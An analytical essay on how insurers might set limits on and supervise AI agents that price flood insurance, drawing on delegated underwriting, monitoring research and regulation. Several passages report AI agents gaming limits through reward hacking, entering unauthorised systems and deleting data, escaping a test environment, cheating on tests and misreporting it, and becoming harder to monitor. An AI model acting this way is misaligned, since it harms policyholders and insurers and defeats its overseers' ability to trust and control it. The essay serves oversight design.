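Insurers have long let outsiders commit their money within limits. Under delegated underwriting authority, an insurer allows another firm to issue policies on its behalf, and the insurer pays the claims. Americans call such a firm a managing general agent, and Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, calls it a coverholder. A written contract specifies which kinds of property the firm may insure and where, how it must calculate prices, and the largest sum it may insure under one policy. The contract usually caps the total premium for the year too. The firm refers anything outside these limits to the insurer's underwriters. It sends the insurer regular lists of policies and claims, known as bordereaux, and the insurer audits its files.

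Much of this carries over to AI agents. The insurer remains liable without approving each policy, and the contract limits both each sale and the total. Contracts usually run for a fixed term, so someone has to reconsider the authority before renewing it. In some respects an AI agent would be easier to supervise than a firm. The insurer could test it on thousands of invented applications before giving it any authority, receive its reports every hour, and withdraw its access in seconds.

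Transit Casualty, a US insurer, collapsed in 1985 after giving managing general agents wide authority and supervising them poorly. *Failed Promises*, a 1990 report from a congressional subcommittee, found similar problems at other insolvent insurers. The US state regulators' model law on managing general agents now calls for an on-site review at least twice a year and a written contract with specified limits, but the contract does little good if nobody at the insurer reads the agent's reports.

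The comparison is weaker on motives. An outside firm has a licence and a reputation to lose, and often a share of the profit. It may also earn commission on volume, which tempts it to sell policies too cheaply. An AI agent earns no commission, but if an insurer scores it on the number of policies it renews, the agent has the same incentive to underprice them and no licence to lose.

Speed is a bigger difference. A small firm that reports monthly might issue a few hundred policies before the insurer sees a problem. An agent could send all 10,000 offers in an afternoon, so the insurer needs the report before the offers go out.

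The contract with a human firm also leaves out a great deal. A competent underwriter would question a riverside house that cost no more to insure than one on a hill, even if the contract never mentioned elevation. The FSB's reason for dropping "synthetic employees" applies here too. An agent's written authority has to cover the steps that lead to a price, such as repairing data, even though a contract between two insurance businesses can mostly leave those steps to professional habit.

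### Limits for prices, models and capital

The table shows four limits an insurer might set, with invented numbers. The FSB generally prefers firms to set performance thresholds before they see the outputs, because a firm that waits can talk itself into accepting whatever it gets. The same reasoning applies to these limits.

| Limit | Example setting | What would trigger it | How a loss could build up inside it |
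|---|---|---|---|
| Price change per policy | 10% up or down in a year | A riverside home's price falls by half | The agent cuts every price by 9% each year |
| Accumulation per flood zone | $330 million of insured property | The agent tries to insure one home too many | Customers accept more open offers than usual |
| Change in modelled loss between runs | 5% up or down | Average annual loss falls from $12 million to $10 million | New policies offset the missing losses |
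| Capital moved per day | $5 million | The agent requests a single transfer of $8 million | The agent moves $4.9 million every day |

Suppose the 10,000 homes bring in $15 million of premium against $12 million of expected claims. An agent that cuts every price by 9% a year stays within its price-change limit on every policy, so underwriters see no exceptions. After three years, total premium is $15 million × 0.91³, or about $11.3 million, which no longer covers the expected claims. The insurer therefore also needs a limit on the total, perhaps that premium for the same homes may not fall by more than 3% a year. That limit would stop the agent in the first year.

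**Accumulation.** The 1,000 low-lying homes are worth $300,000 each, or $300 million together. With a cap of $330 million for the zone, the agent can add 100 more. Each policy could be acceptable by itself, but if a flood put a metre of water in all 1,100 homes, the insurer would pay $93.5 million at the earlier figure of $85,000 per home, nearly eight times its expected annual claims.

The insurer should count open offers towards the cap, or at least assume a high rate of acceptance. Suppose the agent has room for 100 more homes on the flood plain and has 800 offers open. Customers normally accept one offer in ten, so the agent expects 80 sales and appears to be within the cap. But if the offers are too cheap, one in four customers might accept, and the insurer would have 200 new homes on the flood plain.

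The insurer should also measure accumulation from the homes' map coordinates and insured values. If it uses modelled flood loss instead, the false elevations that make the homes look safe will also make accumulation in the zone look lower than it is.

A 5% limit on the change in total modelled loss would have stopped the run with the faulty elevations. But if the insurer had also added 2,000 ordinary homes that year, each with an average annual loss of $1,000, the total would have returned to exactly $12 million and the limit would not have stopped the run. Comparing only the homes present in both runs avoids this. Separate limits for different kinds of home also help, because the modelled loss for the low-lying group fell by two thirds.

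An agent with a $5 million daily limit on moving capital can still shift more than $100 million in a month by moving $4.9 million on each of 21 trading days. It might do so for innocent reasons, or because approval slows it down and its instructions reward speed. The FSB notes that agents may engage in reward hacking, which means finding a loophole that raises their score without achieving the real goal. A rolling monthly limit closes this particular loophole. For flood risk, the insurer would also want to limit how much of the money is exposed to the same event.

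### What a spot check can find

Sampling sounds like a natural companion to limits, since people could examine some of the decisions that no limit flagged. In the elevation example, 1,000 of the 10,000 quotes are faulty, or 10%. The false elevations look much like real ones, so suppose a reviewer recognises only one faulty quote in 20. Each quote in the sample then has a 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 chance of revealing the fault. For a sample of 100:

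probability of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Checking 100 quotes at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours, and the reviewer will more likely than not find nothing. Raising the chance of finding the fault to 95% would take about 600 quotes and 150 hours. Making the fault easier to recognise would take much less reviewing time. If a map on the screen helped the reviewer spot half of the faulty quotes, a sample of 100 would be enough to find the fault more than 99% of the time.

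Even 39% may be too high, because the formula assumes that each failure to recognise a faulty quote is independent of the others. Suppose instead that one reviewer in 20 knows the area and spots every false elevation, while the other 19 never spot any. The average recognition rate is the same, but a single reviewer given a sample of 100 has only about a 5% chance of finding the fault. Giving the same reviewer a bigger sample would barely help.

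A limit on how many elevations the agent fills in would work better than any of this. Suppose it normally fills in about 50 in a portfolio of this size, and the insurer sets the limit at 200. If this month's count is 1,000, the run stops before any offers go out, without anyone having to recognise a false elevation or even open a file.

The count works only if the software records which values came from a survey and which the agent supplied. If a supplier's system had already filled the gaps, the agent's count would be zero. To catch such values, an insurer could ask its suppliers to label estimates and could also count identical elevations.

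### What happens when an agent reaches a limit

A limit is useful only if someone has time to review the cases it flags. Suppose that in an ordinary year the price changes on the 10,000 homes average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six percentage points. A 10% limit would send about 960 files to underwriters, or 240 hours of work. A 15% limit would send about 120 files.

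If a bad hurricane season makes reinsurance more expensive and the average price rises by 8%, the 10% limit sends about 3,700 files to the underwriters. That is 930 hours of work when they are already busiest, and they will be tempted to approve the files in bulk. The insurer could keep the queue short by measuring each price against the average change for similar homes instead. But that would hide an error that raised every price equally, which is another reason for a separate limit on the total.

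Some limits should stop the agent altogether. The FSB uses "kill switch" for anything from a complete shutdown, as with trading algorithms, to a gradual return from autonomous to human operation. A complete shutdown suits an agent that moves capital, provided someone checks for half-finished transactions. It suits renewals less well, because a family whose policy expires during the shutdown could lose its flood cover. For renewals, the insurer might stop the agent changing prices but let it keep answering questions. The insurer could then extend expiring policies on last year's terms until a person has looked at the problem. It should rehearse this process, since staff who haven't priced a policy by hand for two years may be slow at it.

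### Risks that nobody listed

Counting filled-in elevations is obvious once someone has described the fault. Critics of exception handling say the same of limits in general, because each one reflects a risk that somebody had already thought of. The next fault might be a supplier starting to report heights in feet instead of metres. No elevations would be missing, so a count of missing values would not catch it.

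Limits on results partly answer this objection. A change of units would make most houses appear more than three times as high, and modelled flood losses would probably fall sharply. The limit on modelled loss would stop the run even if nobody had anticipated the cause. But because the limit relies on a comparison with last year, it would miss an error that was already there. To catch that, the insurer needs to check against a source outside its own system, such as a public elevation map.

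A list of permitted actions also covers more than a list of prohibited ones. Nobody can list every bad action an agent might take, but an insurer can require approval for any step it hasn't expressly allowed. The FSB checkpoint for steps outside the original scope would work this way. The permissions are hard to word, however. "Prepare the property data" would permit the agent to fill in a thousand elevations, while "use only the elevations supplied" would stop it at every blank field, including the many harmless ones. The insurer probably wants something in between, such as permission to fill in a few, but then it has to choose a number again. There seem to be no published trials of such limits on insurance agents, so how well they work in practice is largely unknown.

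### Authority that widens

The other serious objection is that people will gradually loosen the limits. Suppose underwriters approve 98% of the exceptions they see. A manager reasonably concludes that the 10% limit is too tight and raises it to 15%, which cuts the queue from 960 files to 120. A year later someone gives the agent access to another database to save time. A year with few floods is poor evidence that either change is safe. After enough small changes like these, the agent more or less runs the flood business, though nobody decided that it should.

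An agent's authority can also grow without any decision by the insurer. The FSB warns that suppliers may change the model underlying an AI system without adequate notice, so an insurer could apply limits set for the old model to a more capable one. The draft recommends checking the logs for scope creep, such as an agent querying databases it doesn't need for its task. It also recommends that the staff who built a system should not monitor it after launch.

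Delegated underwriting suggests another protection, an expiry date on the agent's authority. If an agent's permissions lapsed every 12 months, someone would have to compare what it can do now with what the insurer originally approved, and sign off on the difference. This takes little work, though people can approve a renewal without checking it, as they can with any other approval.

All of this assumes that an agent will stop when it reaches a limit. DIGIT reports that in one test described in the FSB's final report, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. According to The Express Tribune, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Neither case involved pricing flood insurance, but an agent doing that work could also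 fail to follow an instruction such as "never move more than $5 million a day". The insurer therefore needs separate software that blocks transfers over the limit.

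## The case for software that supervises the agents

Software that blocks a transfer over the limit is already a very simple supervisor. Some people want software to check far more, including how an agent repairs data, which prices it quotes and why. Their main argument is that people can't review an agent's work quickly enough. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to renew each of the 10,000 home policies. A person who spent one minute on each step would need more than 33,000 hours to read all two million. That is a year's work for 18 or 19 full-time staff, and they would have to finish before the offers went out.

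Regulators partly accept this argument. In its draft, the FSB accepts that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or done by AI, though firms and individuals remain accountable for the results. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, which IOSCO, their international body, calls "AI as a judge". The headline slightly overstates the FSB's position, because the FSB treats AI monitoring as a supplement to human oversight.

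Automated checking could save a lot of work. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 prices are faulty, and the software catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of the sound ones. Underwriters would receive about 219 alarms, 19 of them real. At 15 minutes each, checking the alarms would take about 55 hours, compared with 2,500 hours to review every price by hand. But if the software also flagged 2% of the two million steps, it would raise 40,000 alarms, which would take four times as long to check as all the prices. A useful monitor therefore has to check only selected items or raise very few false alarms.

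### Agents that check one another's work

*Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (Dong, 2025) describes a detailed design for reinsurance. Dong works at the company Reinsurance Analytics and so has a professional interest in the subject, although the design leaves final authority with human experts.

One of the test cases is a treaty, or reinsurance contract, that covers coastal property against wind and flood. The reinsurer pays nothing on the first $50 million of a loss and then up to $100 million, so a $120 million storm would cost it $70 million. Specialised agents, all built on the same language model, handle the treaty as follows:

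1. A treaty agent reads the contract and sends the other agents its terms, including an exclusion that applies to storm surge but not to flooding in general.
2. A hazard agent runs catastrophe simulations and shares the distribution of losses.
3. A pricing agent proposes a premium.
4. A capital agent calculates that the deal would push the solvency ratio below its minimum under stress. It sends a "constraint", which the pricing agent must satisfy.
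5. A portfolio agent sends a "critique", because the reinsurer already covers more coastal property than its own policy allows.
6. The pricing agent revises the offer until it meets both objections.
7. A governance agent checks that the agents' figures are consistent. It refers anything unresolved to a person, and a separate agent keeps a log.

Dong calls the general framework a Reinsurance Constrained Multi-Agent Simulation Process, or R-CMASP, and defines it by nine components:

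⟨S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Ωᵢ}, O, C, R, N, U⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | In the coastal treaty |
|---|---|---|
| S | The state of the whole business | Contract terms, insured property, modelled losses, capital |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i | The pricing agent can propose a premium |
| T | How actions change the state, as calculated by simulators | Accepting the treaty raises the capital requirement |
| Ωᵢ | What agent i can observe | The capital agent sees losses and solvency figures |
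| O | The probability of each observation | An agent may get a partial or noisy view |
| C | Which agents can send messages to which | The capital agent can object to a price |
| R | Scores for the outcome | Profit per unit of capital, with penalties for accumulation |
| N | Rules about behaviour | The firm's limit on coastal property |
| U | Outside legal and solvency constraints | The Solvency II capital requirement |

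The rules in N and U determine a set F of admissible combinations of state and action. The definition then requires every action to stay inside F:

Pr[(sₜ, aₜ) ∈ F at every step t] = 1

The agents seek the best score within those rules, so extra profit can never justify a breach. A case ends when every action is admissible, no critique is outstanding, and no agent acting alone could improve the overall score without breaking a rule. Dong calls this an operational equilibrium and proves that one exists, but the proof assumes that the agents eventually stop exchanging messages and that the governance agents always force a breach to be corrected. Experiments are needed to determine whether real language models behave that way.

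Dong tested four systems on 500 synthetic treaties: a fixed set of pricing formulas, a single language model with access to the same simulators, the full team of agents, and the same team without its governance and human-referral agents. Lower values are better in every column except capital efficiency, which is the expected return per unit of required capital.

| System | Pricing variance | Capital efficiency | Clause interpretation error | Share of treaties referred to people |
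|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formulas | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Single model | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Full team | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Team without governance | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The full team's pricing variance was 37% lower than the formulas', and its capital efficiency was 12% higher. It made about 28% fewer errors than the single model when interpreting clauses. The last row is the best evidence for automated supervision. Without governance, the team interpreted contracts slightly worse than the single model did, so dividing the work among specialists improved interpretation only when another agent checked their work.

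I find the pricing result much less persuasive. Variance measures how consistent prices are, and the false elevations would produce consistently wrong prices. Fixed formulas always return the same price for the same inputs, so their variance must come from differences between the treaties or the simulated losses. Some of those may be real differences in risk, which a good price should reflect.

The treaties are synthetic because real ones are confidential. Their main statistics fall within published market ranges, and the ranking of the systems stayed the same when Dong raised or lowered the solvency thresholds by 10%. Rare contract wordings and extreme dependence between hazards matter a great deal for tail losses, and Dong acknowledges that the generator may underrepresent both.

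The experiment also enforces the rules less strictly than the definition requires. The definition makes a breach impossible, but in the experiment the capital, portfolio and governance agents enforce the limits, and they are also language models. The team without governance occasionally broke capital or portfolio limits. An insurer that wants the guarantee in the definition needs ordinary code to block any decision that would break a limit.

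### A measure of the agents' confidence

*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates how likely a whole chain of work is to have succeeded, based on the language models' confidence as they generated their outputs. In the chain, one agent prepares insurance data, another builds a model that predicts the number of claims, a third reviews both, and a fourth explains the results.

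A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a probability. The monitor averages the logarithms of those probabilities and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1:

q = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) ÷ L]

Here L is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 give a q of about 0.69. Dividing by L stops long answers from scoring badly just because they are long.

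The researchers use earlier validation runs to fit a function that converts q into an estimated probability that the agent completed its task. They don't use q itself as that probability because a fluent answer can still be wrong.

The monitor then combines these estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which steps depend on which and has a table of probabilities for each step. The last table gives the workflow a 99% chance of success if the model, its review and the explanation are all sound, and a 1% chance otherwise. If each of the three had an independent 80% chance of being sound, the workflow's chance of success would be about 51%, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. In the researchers' own example, where the steps are not independent, most steps score around 80% and the whole workflow scores 55%. A manager who looked only at the individual scores could easily miss how uncertain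 the whole workflow is.

The monitor does not yet raise an alarm. Custers and Aslansefat suggest that a score far outside the normal range could trigger a human review, but they set no threshold. Their results suggest that choosing one would be difficult. They ran the system ten times on the original data with each of three small language models, and then on 20 datasets they had altered, for example by deleting values or adding noise.

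| Language model | Altered datasets in which the agents detected a problem | Average workflow confidence, original data | Average workflow confidence, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 55.1% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 60.1% | 58.3% |

The detection rates in the second column come from the agents, not the Bayesian network. The network's confidence score hardly changed when the data were bad, and with Llama 3.1 it rose slightly. Llama 2 had the highest confidence and detected the fewest problems. An alarm triggered by low confidence would have gone off more often for the models that detected more problems.

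The score did change a lot with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. It was 87% when every agent had a low temperature, and 43% when most agents had a moderate temperature and the explanation agent had a high one. In these tests, the monitor was much better at detecting erratic writing than bad data.

These models are small and very old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones would probably detect more problems. Better models may not fix the confidence score, though, because filling a blank with a typical elevation is routine, and language models tend to assign high probabilities to routine text. Averaging can also hide a doubtful number. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.1, q falls only from 0.99 to 0.97, even if the doubtful token is the elevation of a house by a river.

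The agents were also less reliable at noticing missing values than at noticing changes in the mix of customers, and the elevation problem began with missing values.

### When the monitor makes the same mistake

A second language model is most useful when it is right about the cases that the first gets wrong. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and found that their errors were often correlated. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

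The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a monitor misses an agent's error. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) addresses supervision more directly. When language models graded other models' answers, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Mistakes also became more similar as models became more capable. Both papers measured models that are now nearly two years old, and neither tested insurance work.

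Suppose an insurer tests a monitor on randomly chosen mistakes, and it catches 90% of them. The agent it supervises then gets 100 of 10,000 prices wrong. If those errors are as easy to spot as the ones in the test, the monitor would miss about ten. If it tends to fail on the same cases as the agent, it might miss 60, and the insurer's test would not reveal this. A better test would use errors that agents have actually made, preferably ones that took people a long time to find.

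Buying the monitor from a different company should help somewhat, but I expect giving it different information to help more. A second language model that reads the agent's log may well accept the filled-in elevations as normal practice. A simple program that compares each elevation with a public map would catch most of the thousand errors without any knowledge of insurance. It would fail only if the map was also wrong, or if the insurer's supplier had used the same map. A similar problem can affect many firms at once when they share a model or data.

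### Agents that break the rules

Agents also sometimes break rules to complete a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five leading models it put through a set of cybersecurity tests cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, so an agent's own account of its work is weak evidence that it followed the rules.

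AISI used an automated monitor to find the cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by running it on cases that people had already identified. Even so, AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. An insurer could follow the same procedure and treat its own results as lower bounds too.

Monitoring may also become harder. In a common arrangement, one advanced agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text the other writes while planning them. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how such oversight might erode. By December, AISI had test results, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues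 (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

These findings come from general testing of advanced models, and insurers have some advantages. An agent that renews policies can do most of its damage only through a few systems, such as the property database, pricing software and payment system. The insurer controls those systems and can record what passes through them. A monitor can check the elevations an agent writes to the database without relying on the agent to explain itself truthfully. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), which includes financial services among the high-stakes settings for agents, cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

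### What software can calculate and what it can only estimate

Ordinary code can check some rules without a language model. For example, it can compare a transfer with a limit and give the same answer every time. Other checks require judgement, and many rules combine an exact calculation with an uncertain input.

| Check | What code can calculate exactly | What remains an estimate or a judgement |
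|---|---|---|
| Solvency ratio | Available capital ÷ required capital | The 1-in-200-year loss |
| Accumulation | Total insured value inside a mapped zone | Whether the next flood will stay inside the zone |
| Data repair | How many elevations the agent filled in | Whether the values are right |
| Treaty exclusion | Whether the contract mentions storm surge | Whether a court would count a particular flood as storm surge |

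An exact rule such as the solvency ratio can give false reassurance. Suppose the insurer of the 10,000 homes has $60 million of available capital. With the false elevations, the model gives a 1-in-200-year loss of $50 million and an average annual loss of $10 million, so the simplified formula used earlier requires $40 million of capital. The insurer's solvency ratio is 60 ÷ 40 = 150%, well above a minimum of 100%.

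Now suppose the true 1-in-200-year loss is $87 million, because one flood would hit nearly all the low-lying homes. The true average loss is $12 million, so the insurer needs the difference, $75 million, and its ratio is 80%. Software that blocked every action with a ratio below 100% would still have let all 10,000 offers go out, because it would have calculated the ratio correctly from the wrong loss estimates.

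Dong's design would not necessarily prevent this. Its exposure agent resolves missing or inconsistent property data and passes the results to the other agents, which use them to calculate losses, prices and capital. The governance agent checks whether those figures are consistent, but figures based on the same false elevations usually will be. Another agent looks for conflicts between catastrophe models, but two models that use the same false elevations could produce matching results that are both wrong. The design needs to check the data against a source that the exposure agent can't change before any of the other agents use them.

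When an exact rule detects a breach, the software has to respond. One of Dong's proofs replaces each forbidden action with the closest permitted one. That is mathematically sound and may suit a small rounding error, but it would be a bad general policy for an insurer. Suppose a faulty model halves the price of insuring a riverside home, and the firm allows cuts of up to 10%. Software that automatically changed the cut to 10% would send out a price that complied with the rule but was still far too low, and it would remove the clearest sign of the fault. Blocking the offer and keeping a record of the halved price would give an underwriter something to investigate.

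A language model is more useful as a monitor where no exact rule exists, such as in reading unusual contract wording. It will sometimes flag acceptable decisions and miss bad ones, so the cases it flags should normally go to a person, and its approval should never override a limit enforced by code. Under this arrangement, the 219 alarms in the earlier example are manageable if the underwriters who receive them have time to review them.

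Strict rules also need to allow for legitimate exceptions. Dong notes that real institutions have soft limits and temporary waivers, which the framework's hard constraints do not represent. After a severe hurricane, for example, a reinsurer's management might decide to exceed its usual limit on coastal property for a month while it arranges more cover. Software that enforces the usual limit would block the plan, so a named person needs the authority to change the limit through a system the agent can't access.

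## The case for relying on existing rules and liability

Insurers had managers who could change a limit, and supervisors who checked on those managers, long before AI agents existed. Many people in the industry think these checks are enough. In their view, a firm is already responsible for its prices, capital and treatment of customers whatever tools it uses, so new rules for agents would add cost without making anyone safer.

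This argument is stronger than it may sound coming from firms that would have to follow the rules. A wrong elevation figure does the same damage whether an agent, an analyst or a spreadsheet supplied it. A rule that applied only to agents would not cover analysts or spreadsheets, and it might lead an insurer to keep using them even if the agent made fewer mistakes.

### What the industry told the Financial Stability Board

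The FSB received more than 100 responses when it asked for comments on its draft practices in the summer of 2026. The insurance associations mostly liked the draft, largely because it was voluntary, but they wanted the final version to rely more on controls that firms already have.

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), in its *Response to Consultation*, describes many AI risks as extensions of the model, operational and data risks that insurers already manage. The *Response to Consultation* from GFIA, the industry's global federation, uses much of the same wording, so it adds little independent support. GFIA also warns against "duplicative compliance burdens", but concedes that agentic AI may bring new or amplified risks.

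European insurers can point to a longer list of laws. Insurance Europe's *Response to Consultation* names the EU's AI Act, its Solvency II rules on capital, and its laws on data protection, digital resilience and insurance sales. Insurance Europe wants insurers to build any new practices into their existing processes instead of running a separate system for AI. The response also repeats a warning from the supervisor EIOPA that too broad a definition of AI would make supervisors spend their limited time on familiar statistical methods. That is a fair point, but it is also a reason for supervisors to spend more of their time on agents.

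In its *Response to Consultation*, the German insurers' association (Gesamtverband der Deutschen Versicherungswirtschaft) wants supervisors to judge each application by its risk rather than treat a technology as risky in itself. In flood insurance, an AI agent and a fixed formula that set the same prices would then face the same requirements. But an agent, unlike a fixed formula, can decide to fill in a thousand blank fields. If supervisors count that freedom as part of the application, the association's test could justify stricter treatment of agents.

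Other groups warn against acting too early. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to Consultation* (2026) says that premature, uniform controls on agents "could hinder innovation without necessarily improving risk management". The General Insurance Association of Japan's *Response to Consultation* adds that failing to use AI in areas such as fraud detection could be a risk.

Two finance associations also question the value of human checking. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) opposes manual reviews that add nothing, and thinks supervisors should ask whether oversight works in practice rather than whether a review step formally exists. The Institute of International Finance (IIF)'s *Response to Consultation* would replace "human oversight" with "human accountability and effective oversight". The experiments on radiologists and recruiters lend some support to both positions.

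The same two responses contain the best evidence against relying on existing controls alone. One of these controls is model risk management, the rules and routines a financial firm uses to test, approve and monitor its models. GFMA says some of these practices may not transfer to agents, because the few companies that supply most large language models don't share their training data or testing methods. It also says that approval before launch is not enough for systems whose capabilities may change afterwards. IIF reports that more than half of the firms in its 2026 survey can't validate outside models as thoroughly as their own.

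Both associations conclude that supervisors should accept substitute controls where full validation is impossible. A supervisor could just as reasonably conclude that a firm that can't test the model properly should give the agent less authority.

### What American regulators approve

US state insurance laws generally forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An inadequate rate is too low to cover claims and expenses, so in principle the law already forbids badly underpriced flood cover. For ordinary home insurance, the insurer files its rating formula with the state, and in California it must wait for approval. It must then charge the prices the formula produces. An agent working under a filed formula couldn't cut every price by 9% a year, as in the earlier example, unless the insurer filed new rates.

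These controls are weaker outside the ordinary market. Surplus lines insurers, which cover properties that other insurers turn down, can generally set prices without filing them. They insure many coastal and wildfire-prone homes.

Two states also review catastrophe models. Florida set up a commission for this in 1995, after Hurricane Andrew. Its experts test each hurricane model against published standards, and an insurer that uses a model to set hurricane rates must choose one the commission has accepted and may not modify it. The standards also require that missing inputs be treated in an actuarially sound way and that the model's output report describe that treatment. This comes closer to addressing the elevation problem than most AI rules do.

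California long required insurers to base wildfire rates on past losses. Regulations completed in December 2024 let them use wildfire and flood models that the state has reviewed, provided they also write more policies in high-risk areas. The state finished its first reviews of wildfire models in the summer of 2025.

Both states review a particular version of a model, but neither can review in advance the property data that an agent will later enter into it. Suppose the insurer's filed formula charges $1,250 for a home on high ground and $3,750 for one on low ground. If an agent records a low-lying riverside house as being on high ground, it will charge $1,250. The insurer has then broken the law by charging the wrong rate, but an examiner will miss the error unless they check the elevation itself, because the premium matches the elevation on file.

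Professional standards have a similar gap. The US standard on catastrophe modelling, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38 (current version 2021), requires actuaries to understand the model they use, decide whether it suits the purpose, and check that its inputs and results are reasonable. An actuary who followed it would probably ask about a thousand identical elevations. But the standard applies to actuaries, not to AI agents. If an actuary signs a rate filing once a year while an agent repairs property data every night, the standard clearly covers the filing but may not cover the repairs.

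State insurance commissioners' guidance on AI mostly explains how existing law applies. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin in December 2023, and about half of the states had issued a version of it by late 2025. The bulletin states that insurers' decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law, even when they rely on a supplier's system. It also states that each insurer should have a written programme for governing AI. In May 2025, the commissioners asked for views on a model law that would go further than the bulletin, according to a briefing on Mondaq.

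In the meantime, the commissioners have been testing a set of questions for examiners. The pilot began in March 2026 in 12 states (Coverager, *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook*), including Florida and California (Monitaur, *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month*). States have used the questions when examining insurers' finances and conduct towards customers (NAIC minutes, 2026). By August the commissioners had renamed the set the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). They have also widened the pilot to cover machine learning (Law360, *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*).

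The tool lets regulators check the industry's claim that existing controls work, but trade groups criticised it heavily (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). They had some reason to worry that it would create new duties indirectly. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq calls the pilot a de facto early examination that may influence what regulators look at next. In February 2026, the commissioners discussed adding wording that parts of the tool were "not intended to create new requirements", according to meeting minutes (NAIC, 2026).

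The commissioners hoped to adopt a final version at their autumn meeting, according to earlier minutes from NAIC (2026). States planned to use their examination powers to keep insurers' answers confidential. Insurers may answer more frankly as a result, but outsiders will learn little about whether the controls worked.

California is still gathering basic facts about how insurers use AI. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported in November that the state's insurance department had asked insurers for this information. The department already approves rates in advance, so if it has to ask, rate filings evidently don't include everything it wants to know.

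### What European law leaves out for property

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties, including human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. In insurance, the high-risk category covers systems used for risk assessment and pricing in individuals' life and health policies. It leaves out home, flood and wildfire insurance, cover for businesses, reinsurance, and insurers' investments. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

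The omission follows from how the Act classifies AI systems. As the Gesamtverband der Deutschen Versicherungswirtschaft points out, the Act sorts them by their threat to people's life, health or fundamental rights. Other laws govern insurers' solvency.

EIOPA's opinion on AI governance, published on 6 August 2025, covers insurers' AI systems that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, so it applies to an agent that prices flood cover. It sets out for national supervisors what existing insurance law implies for data quality, record-keeping, explanations and human oversight, with more expected of riskier uses. It creates no new duties, which suits the trade associations. It also leaves each insurer to decide which of an agent's steps need a person's approval.

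Solvency II gives supervisors stronger powers over capital. An insurer that wants to calculate its capital requirement with its own model needs its supervisor's approval. It must show that the model's data are accurate, complete and appropriate, and that managers use the model to run the business. These tests also apply to models bought from a supplier. The insurer also needs approval for major changes to the model, and its policy on changes must account for the combined effect of small ones.

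Those rules could cover agents without any new law. If an insurer lets an agent fill in missing elevations or choose a model's settings, its supervisor could treat this as a major change that needs approval. But the insurer could call the agent an office tool that only prepares data, so that the approved model would remain unchanged on paper.

Most European insurers use a standard formula instead. For floods, it multiplies the insured value in each zone by a fixed factor for that zone. False elevations would therefore not affect the capital figure, but the premiums would still be wrong. The formula also applies the same factor to a house on the riverbank and one up the hill in the same zone.

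Some financial firms are also subject to rules on climate risk. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers' solvency, replaced its 2019 climate guidance in December 2025. Under the new guidance, it expects firms to test themselves against climate scenarios and understand the gaps in their data. From January 2027, revised Solvency II rules will require EU insurers with material exposure to climate risk to analyse at least two long-term scenarios. The US banking agencies, by contrast, withdrew their climate principles for large banks in 2025. Scenario tests can help estimate how a warmer world would affect a portfolio, but they start from the recorded elevations of its properties, including any false ones.

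### Agents outside the guidance

A bank that lends against riverside houses may use the same flood models as an insurer. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other banking agencies on 17 April, covers such models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance does not cover an AI agent that chooses the flood model's inputs.

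This matters less than it may seem because the guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers, and under the same footnote, banks should use their general risk management to decide how to control anything the guidance doesn't cover. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance doesn't apply to insurers, though some borrow methods from banks.

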